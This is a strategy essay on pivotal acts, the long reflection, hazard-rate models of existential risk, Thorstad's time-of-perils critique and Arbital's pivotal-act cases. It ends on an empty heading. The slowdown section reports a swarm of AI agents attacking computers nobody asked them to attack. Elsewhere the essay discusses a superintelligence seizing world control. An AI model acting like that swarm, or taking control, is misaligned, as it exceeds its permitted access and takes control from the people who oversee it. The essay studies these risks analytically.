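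The acute risk period changes the value of delay. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable, and a big reason was that he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. If that judgment is right, waiting adds little risk. Once several groups are close to AGI, the risk depends on who waits. If something prevents every group from going ahead, waiting still adds little risk, but if only the most careful group waits, the others have more time to build something dangerous.

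The exception is that the first superintelligence might take control of the world and prevent any others from being built, for good or ill. Then there would be only a single step, and the outcome would depend on whether the first group had aligned its system. A pivotal act is an attempt to get a similar result from a much less ambitious step, with an AI that does only enough to stop the exposure to risk.

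### The long reflection

Bensinger described the stable period as the time between making sure that no one can destroy the world with AGI and working out how to make the long-term future go well. The period is stable in the sense that no one can end the world during it, though AGI and a great deal of other new technology may already exist.

Bensinger considered this very similar to the long reflection, an idea promoted by Ord and MacAskill. In Ord's plan for humanity, the long reflection comes after existential security and before humanity achieves its potential. People use it to think about what they really want before taking any step that could lock in large parts of the future, such as redesigning human biology. They don't need to agree on every detail, but they should be confident about the broad shape of their goal.

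Ord suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. In an interview that Stocker quotes, MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, which would be a very short time if humanity survives for billions of years. Bensinger thinks these periods are far too long, at least in calendar time. He wrote that people might complete the whole reflection in a few years, without making it less thorough, if they could run uploaded minds at high speed.

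The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long reflection would need a world government and might never end. Many small decisions are correlated, and within a few decades they often add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Nobody voted for the changes that cars brought, for example, but few countries could now undo them. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or deflecting an asteroid. People would also get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to consider it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group that liked this world could keep the reflection going indefinitely.

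This is a strong objection to freezing society, but Ord doesn't propose quite that. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that the best route to existential security involves only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Ord also warns that a single point of control could lead to global totalitarianism. But Ord's examples of what should wait include the freedom to adopt radically new biological forms. Some people will want to do that immediately, and somebody would have to stop them, possibly for centuries.

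The objection applies less to MIRI's stable period, because that period requires only that nobody can destroy the world. Fashions, religions and economies could still change. But humanity might then never make the careful decision that the period is for, because the changes Hanson describes could settle the long-run future piece by piece without anyone choosing it. Preventing that would take controls much closer to the ones Hanson fears. A stable period that protects against more therefore needs somebody with more power to maintain it.

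Stocker doubts that people would keep to a long reflection even if they managed to start one. For 500 generations, people would have to give up benefits for the sake of descendants further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. If the first group to colonise the galaxy stood to gain enormously, some group would be tempted to leave early, and others would expect this and try to leave even earlier. Preventing this race might require authoritarian institutions, but the reflection was also supposed to decide whether to have those.

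A short reflection avoids much of this. Stocker considers it the best reply to his own argument, and supports it with a calculation from the literature on simulated worlds. All the humans who have ever lived have together performed about $10^{36}$ mental operations. A computer the size of a planet could in principle perform $10^{42}$ per second, so it could repeat all that thought in about a millionth of a second. But somebody would have to build the computer first, and things could go wrong in the meantime. Stocker also doubts that more thinking would solve the problem. Aristotle, whose society depended on slavery, defended it. Philosophers in a long reflection might be just as blind to whatever their own society depended on. They might also find several good ways to organise a society that argument cannot combine into one.

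Waiting also has downsides. Entire galaxies move beyond humanity's reach every year, though Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is small. The harm to people now alive is harder to dismiss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of existing people count. The case for a long stable period therefore depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people who don't exist yet. A stable period in which safe AI helped to cure diseases would harm existing people much less than one that stopped all progress, including in medicine.

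### Time is not yet a good future

Each of MIRI's first three steps depends on the next, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the one before it. If a pivotal act ended the acute risk period, the people who carried it out could keep power for themselves, governments could spend the following century fighting over resources, or everybody could lose interest in what the future should be like. None of these outcomes requires an unaligned AGI, and humanity could survive them all but still have a poor future. MacAskill's *Better Futures* accordingly treats preventing near-term catastrophes as one way to improve the future, and looks for others that would help humanity flourish if it survives.

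MacAskill's recent name for a good intermediate position is viatopia ("by way of this place"), a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Lost hikers may not know where they should end up, but they can tell that climbing to higher ground and looking around would help. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and aiming straight for it, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks past utopias have mostly looked terrible to later generations. Solving problems one at a time gives no guidance when many huge ones arrive together, for example on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser.

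Forethought describes the long reflection as one proposal for a viatopia. Another viatopia might have no worldwide pause for thought, if its ordinary institutions were good enough at noticing and correcting mistakes. MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society would need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and very low levels of catastrophic risk. It would also encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise its debates so that better arguments tend to win. *Why viatopia is important* quotes another description by MacAskill, in which many moral points of view can flourish and many possible futures remain open.

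Ending the acute risk period would do much to lower catastrophic risk, but it would provide little else on the list and could make some of the other items harder to achieve. A single company that policed every computer in the world might keep everyone safe from AGI while leaving people little freedom to argue about how it used its power. MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep many futures open and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. These aims conflict whenever the stable part is what later generations would most like to change.

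## A simple model of the period, and the doubt that it would end

The value of ending the acute risk period depends on how dangerous the period is, how long it would otherwise last and how safe the world would be afterwards. A simple model can combine all three using the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet.

### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

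Let $h(t)$ be the hazard rate $t$ years from now. The probability $S(T)$ that humanity gets through the next $T$ years without a catastrophe is

$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right).$$

The integral adds up the hazard from now until year $T$, and the total, $H$, is called the cumulative hazard. The expression $\exp(-H)$ means $e$, about 2.718, raised to the power $-H$. If the hazard rate is constant, the cumulative hazard is the rate multiplied by the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year this adds up to 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11%.

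Suppose the hazard is 5% a year. The table shows humanity's chance of surviving the next 100 years in four cases. All the inputs are invented.

| What happens | Cumulative hazard over 100 years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 0.7% |
| Better safety practices halve the hazard for good | 100 × 0.025 = 2.5 | 8% |
| A pause removes the hazard for ten years from year 2, then the old rate returns | 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 | 1% |
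| An act in year 2 cuts the hazard to 0.01% a year | 2 × 0.05 + 98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.11 | 90% |

Survival becomes likely only if the hazard falls a long way and stays low. Halving it would be a huge achievement by ordinary standards, but humanity would still probably not survive the century. The pause makes even less difference, although it removes the danger completely while it lasts.

A pause can still be very valuable if something better follows it. It removes 0.5 from the cumulative hazard, which multiplies the chance of survival by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, whatever else happens. If the act in the last row came in year 12 instead of year 2, humanity's chance of survival would be about 54% without the pause and 90% with it.

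Nobody knows the true hazard rate. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, uses the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these are roughly 0.01% and 0.08% a year. Christiano's estimate of the chance of AI takeover in the single year from November 2026 was nearer 10% than 1%.

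Even the act in the table would not provide existential security. If the hazard stayed at 0.01% a year, humanity would have only about a one in three chance of surviving for 10,000 years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. The hazard therefore has to keep falling towards zero, and a fall in proportion to $1/t$ is too slow, though one in proportion to $1/t^2$ is fast enough.

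### What the model leaves out

Assuming a constant yearly risk exaggerates dangers that humanity faces only once. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall (2024) considers the 0.1% yearly extinction risk that the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, assumed. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which Rendall finds much too low. He argues that the arrival of superintelligence may be a risk humanity faces only once. If humanity had a 30% chance of dying out in the transition and was safe afterwards, its chance of survival would be 70% over both ten years and ten million years.

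This correction works only if the first success by any group ends the danger. Otherwise, the groups' separate attempts together resemble a state risk, and a yearly hazard is the better model.

Gan's model includes both kinds of danger. AI models already in use create a hazard every month, and each advance to a stronger one adds a danger that depends on the size of the advance. A pause stops the second kind but not the first, so the table makes pauses look slightly too good. The table also understates their benefit by assuming that people learn nothing from them. In Gan's model, safety research produces knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model.

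This can make a large difference. Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to an AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. That is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year, far above the invented 5%. If the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same path of development up to a year late, the risk falls to 8%. The result depends on safety research being productive enough, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the hazard.

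The hazard also depends on competition. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends on market structure, scarce resources and institutions as well as technology, because these affect how developers trade speed against safety. The hazard might be higher after a pause than before it if the pause left two desperate rivals with better chips. It might also fall without any pivotal act, for example after a near miss that frightened every developer.

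### When a dangerous act is worth the risk

The table also treats the act itself as perfectly safe. Suppose instead that it has a probability $q$ of causing the catastrophe. Let $H_0$ be the cumulative hazard over the rest of the century if nobody acts, and $H_1$ the cumulative hazard if the act goes well. Humanity's chance is $e^{-H_0}$ without the act and $(1-q)e^{-H_1}$ with it, so the act improves the chance of survival if

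$$q < 1 - e^{-(H_0 - H_1)}.$$

In the example, $H_0$ is 4.9 and $H_1$ is about 0.01, so the act would be worth trying even if it had a 99% chance of killing everybody. That figure assumes the danger would otherwise continue at 5% a year for the whole century. If the danger would have ended by itself after ten years, the break-even point would be 39%, or about 10% if the hazard were 1% a year. People who disagree about how much risk is acceptable in a pivotal act might therefore disagree only about what will happen without one. Yudkowsky's willingness to accept an AGI that might well kill a billion people makes more sense given that he thinks almost everyone will otherwise die.

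The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can usually also act later. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers a superintelligent system that would end all other existential risks if it worked. Each year of waiting exposes humanity to the background hazard $h$, but also gives developers time to make the system safer. It is better to wait as long as the system's chance of working, $1-q$, grows by a larger proportion each year than $h$. If safety work removes a tenth of $q$ every year and $h$ is constant, the best time to act comes when

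$$q = \frac{h}{h + 0.1}.$$

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, this means waiting until $q$ has fallen to about 1%. With the invented 5%, it means acting once $q$ has fallen to 33%, far below the 99% at which acting would still be better than never acting.

In Binder's model, if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually die out, so any gamble becomes worth taking in the end, however small its chance of success. A government that mainly cares about its own survival faces more danger than humanity as a whole, because a rival could destroy it without destroying everyone. A government with a 1% yearly chance of destruction would accept a 9% risk where humanity should accept 1%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could make things worse if it made a system safe enough for such a government to use but not yet safe enough for everyone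 else.

### Why high risk can make safety work less valuable

All of this assumes that the hazard can fall steeply and stay low, which David Thorstad doubts. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, also shows that much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on such a fall. The argument begins with a simple model due to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value $v$, each carries the same probability $r$ of extinction, and nothing has value afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

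$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, but almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

In this model, removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk without affecting later centuries is worth exactly $fv$. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century. By contrast, removing a fixed amount of risk, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%.

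This is surprising, because people usually take a high risk of extinction as a reason to put safety work first. Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and most don't help much. If the value of each century grows as the square of the number of centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

The change that helps most is a later fall in risk. Suppose the risk stays at $r$ for $N$ centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level $r_l$. Removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk is then worth

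$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r(1-r)^{N-1}\,v\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}.$$

The first term is small, since it can never exceed $v$. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe era multiplied by what that era is worth. Thorstad calculates the value, in present centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when $r$ is 20%:

| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
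|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the world afterwards has to be extremely safe. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the paper, compares the situation to that of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense for them to spend a lot on precautions, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

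The pivotal act in the invented example left a hazard of 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, which is the top row of this table. So a fall in the hazard that looks very large over 100 years may still be too small to make the future astronomically valuable.

But Thorstad's table covers actions that help humanity through this century. Any later fall in risk has some other cause, whereas a pivotal act is supposed to cause that fall. Thorstad also considers cutting the risk by a fraction $f$ in every century, which is worth $\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{v}{r}$. At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth only five ninths of a century, and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. By the same formula, a permanent cut from 20% to 0.1% would be worth 995 centuries. Thorstad's mathematics therefore supports the main lesson of the hazard model. He doubts that anyone can make such a cut, and asks whether institutions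 founded today would still be controlling risk millions of years from now.

A pivotal act that only prevented unaligned AGI would also leave the other dangers in place. Removing the risk from unaligned AI would lower Ord's estimate of existential risk this century from about one in six (17%) to about 9%. If the risk stayed the same in every later century, preventing unaligned AGI would raise the value of the future from about five centuries' worth to about ten.

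### Why Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall steeply needs to explain what would cause the fall, and Thorstad finds the usual explanations inadequate.

One explanation for why risk would fall is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that Sagan and Ord say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Less prejudice and more interest in the future would help, but these trends are moderate, and the reduction needed in the table is a hundredfold or more. Governments could also give more weight to future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

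Better global coordination is a more promising cause, because a single country has too little reason to reduce existential risk when most of the people it would protect live elsewhere. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments act for by at most twenty, which is not enough.

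This answer seems too quick. The factor of twenty limits how much more a united world would care about the risk, but it isn't a good guide to how much more that world could do about it. A country that closes its own AGI laboratories doesn't prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. An effective agreement among all countries could close every laboratory, and might cut this one hazard by far more than a factor of twenty. Thorstad would have better grounds to doubt whether countries would reach such an agreement and keep it.

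Settling other planets would mostly protect people from natural disasters such as asteroids, a risk Ord puts at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. It is hard to imagine a hostile superintelligence that controls Earth but can't deal with a few people on Mars. A reader commenting on Thorstad's forum post of the same title (2022) argued that colonies would be much better protected against engineered diseases. Thorstad answered that a group able to infect everyone on Earth with a dormant virus might also manage to send a few infected people to Mars. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but they would be founded far too late to make the period of danger short.

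### Growth and a temporary peak in risk

The explanation Thorstad takes most seriously comes from economics. As countries get richer, pollution often rises and then falls, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) argued that existential risk could follow a similar curve. People who are already rich gain little from consuming more and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety.

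Thorstad made three objections to this model:

- It treats consumption as the source of the danger, but most people who worry about existential risk worry about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology.
- Safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it.
- The model assumes that society spends its money optimally. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would rather let others pay for it.

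Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model answers the first objection. The hazard is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $x$ is the share of possible consumption that society doesn't give up for safety, and $\bar{\delta}$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Better technology now raises the hazard directly. At first people are poor enough that they give up nothing, so the hazard rises. Later they give up more and more, and it falls.

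Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer. Society must also be able to lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety, which requires $\beta > \alpha$. In a simulation with a present hazard of about 0.1% a year, the hazard peaks around 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe.

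Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism, but it settles only part of the dispute. The condition $\beta > \alpha$ assumes that people can buy enough safety, which is roughly what Thorstad questions with the asteroid example, and the model still assumes an optimal planner. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that if a transformative AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the hazard.

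Even if the model is right, the hazard falls slowly. With the simulation's values, it halves about every 170 years in the long run. This could make the distant future safe, but it would help little if several groups could build an unaligned AGI within the next few years. A pivotal act is supposed to reduce the hazard by a comparable amount almost at once.

The model does suggest that stopping technological progress altogether would be a problem, because a society that stayed forever at a level of technology with some existential risk would eventually suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This isn't an argument against a treaty that halts only AGI. They note in their 2024 paper that slowing one dangerous technology and speeding up a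 protective one may reduce risk more than changing the pace of everything.

### How sure anyone has to be

Some critics reply that nobody should be confident that the risk is constant. One reader of the forum post compared humanity to a sports team that forecasters expect to win 30% of its games. If the team wins most of them, it was probably better than the forecasters thought. Similarly, if humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the risk was probably low all along, and the 80th century will probably be fairly safe too.

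This is right about the value of the future, but a more valuable future doesn't automatically make safety work more valuable. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. The future is then worth about 500 centuries on average, compared with only nine if the risk were certain to stay at the average of about 10%. But halving this century's risk is worth only half a century at any of these risk levels. Another reader warned against taking credit for reducing risk in worlds that stay dangerous while counting the enormous futures of worlds that were always safe.

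Uncertainty about whether the risk will *fall* is different. If there is a 10% chance that two dangerous centuries will lead to an era with a risk of 0.01% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth at least 16 centuries. Rendall thinks it is reasonable to assign a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. He admits this is his own judgment, but anyone who rejects the argument has to be very confident that no such fall will happen soon.

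*Time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, gives seven reasons from the researcher Carl Shulman for expecting the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. They include cheap and widespread detection of diseases, local production that could recover from disruption, and aligned AI that blocks threats from misaligned AI. Thorstad replied to similar arguments on the forum that humanity has no chance of surviving indefinitely unless the risk keeps falling fast, so critics need to explain what would cause that fall. He asked them to build explicit models. He also accepted that people who think the risk is high now should probably believe that it will fall later.

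Thorstad leaves out superintelligence, the possible cause of the period's end that matters most for pivotal acts. In a footnote, he mentions Bostrom's idea that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he says the issues are too difficult to address in a paper. His argument therefore casts doubt on several other ways the danger might end, but it doesn't show that a pivotal act using AI would fail. He has separately questioned whether AI will rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. The acceleration of AI research in 2026 makes such rapid improvement harder to doubt, though a superintelligence could also kill everyone.

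Rendall suggests that a benevolent superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all competitors might remove the other existential risks. A reader of Thorstad's post gave a reason to expect this advantage to last. The reader argued that if the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe humanity out, it will be much harder for a later one to do so, because it will face an opponent that is at least as capable and had a head start. Shulman imagines AI police enforcing the same treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. That would answer Thorstad's question about how institutions could last, provided that nobody ever corrupted the police, reprogrammed them or persuaded a government to switch them off.

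## Pivotal or merely helpful: where the line falls

An action is merely helpful if it improves the odds of a good outcome but leaves the strategic situation unchanged. Such an action can still be very valuable, since raising humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 51% would save about 80 million lives on average. Arbital doesn't count it as pivotal, however, and explains why by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards.

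### The deck of cards

The comparison is a reply to people who argue that companies will develop voice-operated assistants instead of AGI because most consumers want assistants. But developing an assistant doesn't stop anybody from developing AGI later. However many chess programs and stock-trading systems companies build, researchers will go on to produce more powerful ones.

In this analogy, a shuffled deck contains a few aces, which represent superintelligences, and many other cards. A red ace leads to a good future and a black ace to a terrible one. Someone deals the cards one at a time until an ace turns up or some other card stops the deal.

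Suppose the deck has 2 red aces and 18 black ones. The first ace to turn up has a 10% chance of being red. Removing a card that isn't an ace makes the first ace turn up slightly sooner, and adding one delays it slightly, but neither changes that chance. Making more of the other cards red doesn't raise it either, and neither does dealing 1% more slowly. An ace that would have turned up in ten years would turn up about five weeks later and be just as likely to be black.

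A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the next ace may still be black. This card represents Arbital's example of the uploaded researchers. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal", because it only slightly improves the odds in the same game. A joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace, also from Arbital, is astronomically significant but not necessarily good, presumably because humanity might need superintelligence to achieve most of what it could.

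The comparison leaves out two things. The game ends with the first ace, but after one group has built a safe AGI, other groups may still be able to build an unsafe one. Waiting also doesn't change the undealt cards, whereas people might be able to make the next AI much safer during a delay of five years, though not one of five weeks.

### Three questions about an action

Arbital has no checklist, but its examples rely on three questions, which are easiest to see in a hypothetical case that fails all of them. People keep an AI in an extremely secure box and choose a theorem in advance. The AI looks for a proof, and a machine checks the proof and then discards it. People outside learn only that the theorem follows from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics. This is about as safe as an untrusted AI can be made, but there is no obvious way to use it to save the world.

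A supporter might answer that the boxed AI would advance mathematics, and that mathematics is useful for alignment research. Arbital considers this argument strained.

**Does the best strategy change afterwards?** The boxed AI would neither solve the alignment problem nor move it into a new phase, and the world would still be in danger. People working on AI risk would have no reason to change their approach much. The uploaded researchers would have a reason to change theirs, because they could stop racing and check their work.

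Whether an action is pivotal depends partly on whether it affects the outcome directly or is one input to a large pool. Many people and machines contribute to mathematics, and mathematics is only one of the things alignment research needs, so a new mathematical contribution is diluted at both stages. An action that takes several steps can still be pivotal. Arbital counts an AI that designs nanotechnology as potentially pivotal, provided its operators then have a direct route to something like enhancing human intelligence.

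Whether an act is pivotal depends partly on whether its effect would have happened anyway. The fifty uploads would be the only uploads in existence, whereas a laboratory that published a safety technique one month before its rivals discovered it would have given the world that technique only a month sooner.

Whether a technology is pivotal depends on how people use it as well as on what it is. Arbital acknowledges that a reader may think of a spectacularly clever use for the boxed AI tomorrow, and says MIRI would then make that AI a high research priority.

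### Arbital's own cases

Arbital sorts imagined events into lists, mostly without explanation. The table's last column shows Arbital's classifications, and the other columns apply the three questions.

| Case | Does the best strategy change? | Is the effect direct? | Would it happen anyway? | Arbital's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer | No | No | Probably, in time | Not significant |
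| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | No | No | Probably, in time | Not significant |
| A very expensive gain of 5 IQ points, unreliable for people who are already very smart | No | No | Perhaps | Not significant |
| A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 | Perhaps | No, but the pool grows enormously | Probably not soon | Borderline |
| A world government that closely monitors "dangerous" technologies | Yes, if it monitors AGI | Yes, if it monitors AGI | Probably not soon | Borderline |
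| Enhancement that makes the best people significantly smarter than anyone unenhanced | Yes | Yes | Probably not soon | Potentially pivotal |
| A task-directed AGI that prevents all hostile superintelligences | Yes | Yes | No | Potentially pivotal |

In the three cases about intelligence, much depends on the details. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if everyone gained 5 points, the number of people above 145 would nearly triple. That might matter a great deal for a field that depends on a few exceptional researchers. Arbital's version is so expensive that few people could have it, and it doesn't work reliably on those most likely to use it for alignment. The gene therapy would transform most of humanity, since only about 9% of people score 120 or more today, but it would not produce anybody smarter than the smartest person alive. If alignment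 is too hard for the best existing minds, having ten times as many capable people might not be enough.

The world government is borderline for a different reason. It could end a race that nothing else would have ended. But Arbital puts "dangerous" in quotation marks, which leaves open which technologies the government would treat as dangerous. If it inspected every uranium mine and virus laboratory but let companies train any AI they liked, the risk from AI would remain. It is also uncertain whether the government's control would last.

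Brain scanning appears on both the good and the bad lists. Using a task-directed AGI to upload people is a potential pivotal act. A very detailed brain scan that reveals how the cortex works, and so quickly leads to an unaligned AI modelled on the brain, is an existential catastrophe. Anyone who funded brain scanning as a route to safety would therefore have to explain why they expected the first outcome rather than the second.

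### The Riemann hypothesis, eleven years after the list

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, so one of Arbital's examples has come true. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the next day volunteers had confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement and had run the proof through several independent checkers.

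This was an enormous event for mathematics. Alpöge wrote that the method also settles the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a much larger family of functions. But *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) points out that mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and that hundreds of papers and books had already explored what would follow from it. Mathematicians hope to learn more from the ideas in the proof than from the conclusion, and Arbital's boxed AI would have thrown those ideas away.

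The proof did not change the strategic situation. Every group that could build an AGI before 20 November could still build one afterwards, and nobody knew any better how to align it. The proof was also one of many new results, since OpenAI alone had released 706 significant mathematical results at once the month before. Somebody would probably have proved the hypothesis eventually without Claude. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI, although his draft of more than 900 pages was unfinished and had problems.

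Yudkowsky treated the proof as a warning about the abilities behind it, calling it a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He compared it to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, though the same production line might soon get there. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams thinks this may be right but also considers the possibility that such intelligence doesn't generalise far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

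The proof could give people a reason to change their plans even if it didn't make their situation any more dangerous. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected it in about 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Someone who therefore concluded that AGI was two years away instead of ten might need a completely different strategy. If this counted as changing the best strategy, any sufficiently surprising news would be pivotal. Arbital's question only makes sense if the change has to come from the dangers people face or the options they have, not just from what they have learned about them.

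It is also unclear whether the new abilities will help with alignment as much as with building AI. If Yudkowsky is right about what people can test, they can test whether an AI program is faster, but the decisive test of whether a superintelligence is aligned may kill everyone if it fails. An AI that can prove almost anything would solve alignment if somebody could express the problem as a theorem. Nobody could name a suitable theorem for the boxed AI, and the ability to prove harder theorems doesn't provide one.

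### The slowdown statements of September 2026

Two events from September 2026 are harder to classify because they concern the race itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for it in an essay published that morning. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed in the evening, adding that the details still needed work.

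*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change of mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

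The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to verify them.

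Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also says that "pacing" does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

In Arbital's comparison, this is a proposal to deal the cards more slowly, though by much more than 1%. Amodei argues that people can now use the time to change the aces. On this account, slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are powerful enough to learn from, so an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If Amodei is right about the size of the effect, a slowdown used this way might well be pivotal.

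The statements on 12 September did not cause such a slowdown. Berkowitz noted that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant and then follow through, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the industry. Amodei acknowledges that his plan also has a limit, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China. On Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available proprietary ones. That lead is too short to allow an extra year, although the laboratories may have a longer one in private.

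The other event was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) According to Reuters, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. If the auditors are good, they may catch dangerous mistakes that a company would have missed. But a company that passes its audit can go on to build something more dangerous, and companies in other countries don't need to be audited. The accord is helpful but not pivotal, because the race continues.

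Both events could still be early steps toward something pivotal. Inspectors who learned to verify a voluntary limit would be very useful to governments that later wanted a binding one. By Arbital's standards, the later agreement would get the credit for ending the danger, unless the statements had made that agreement possible almost by themselves.

### Whether the line is real

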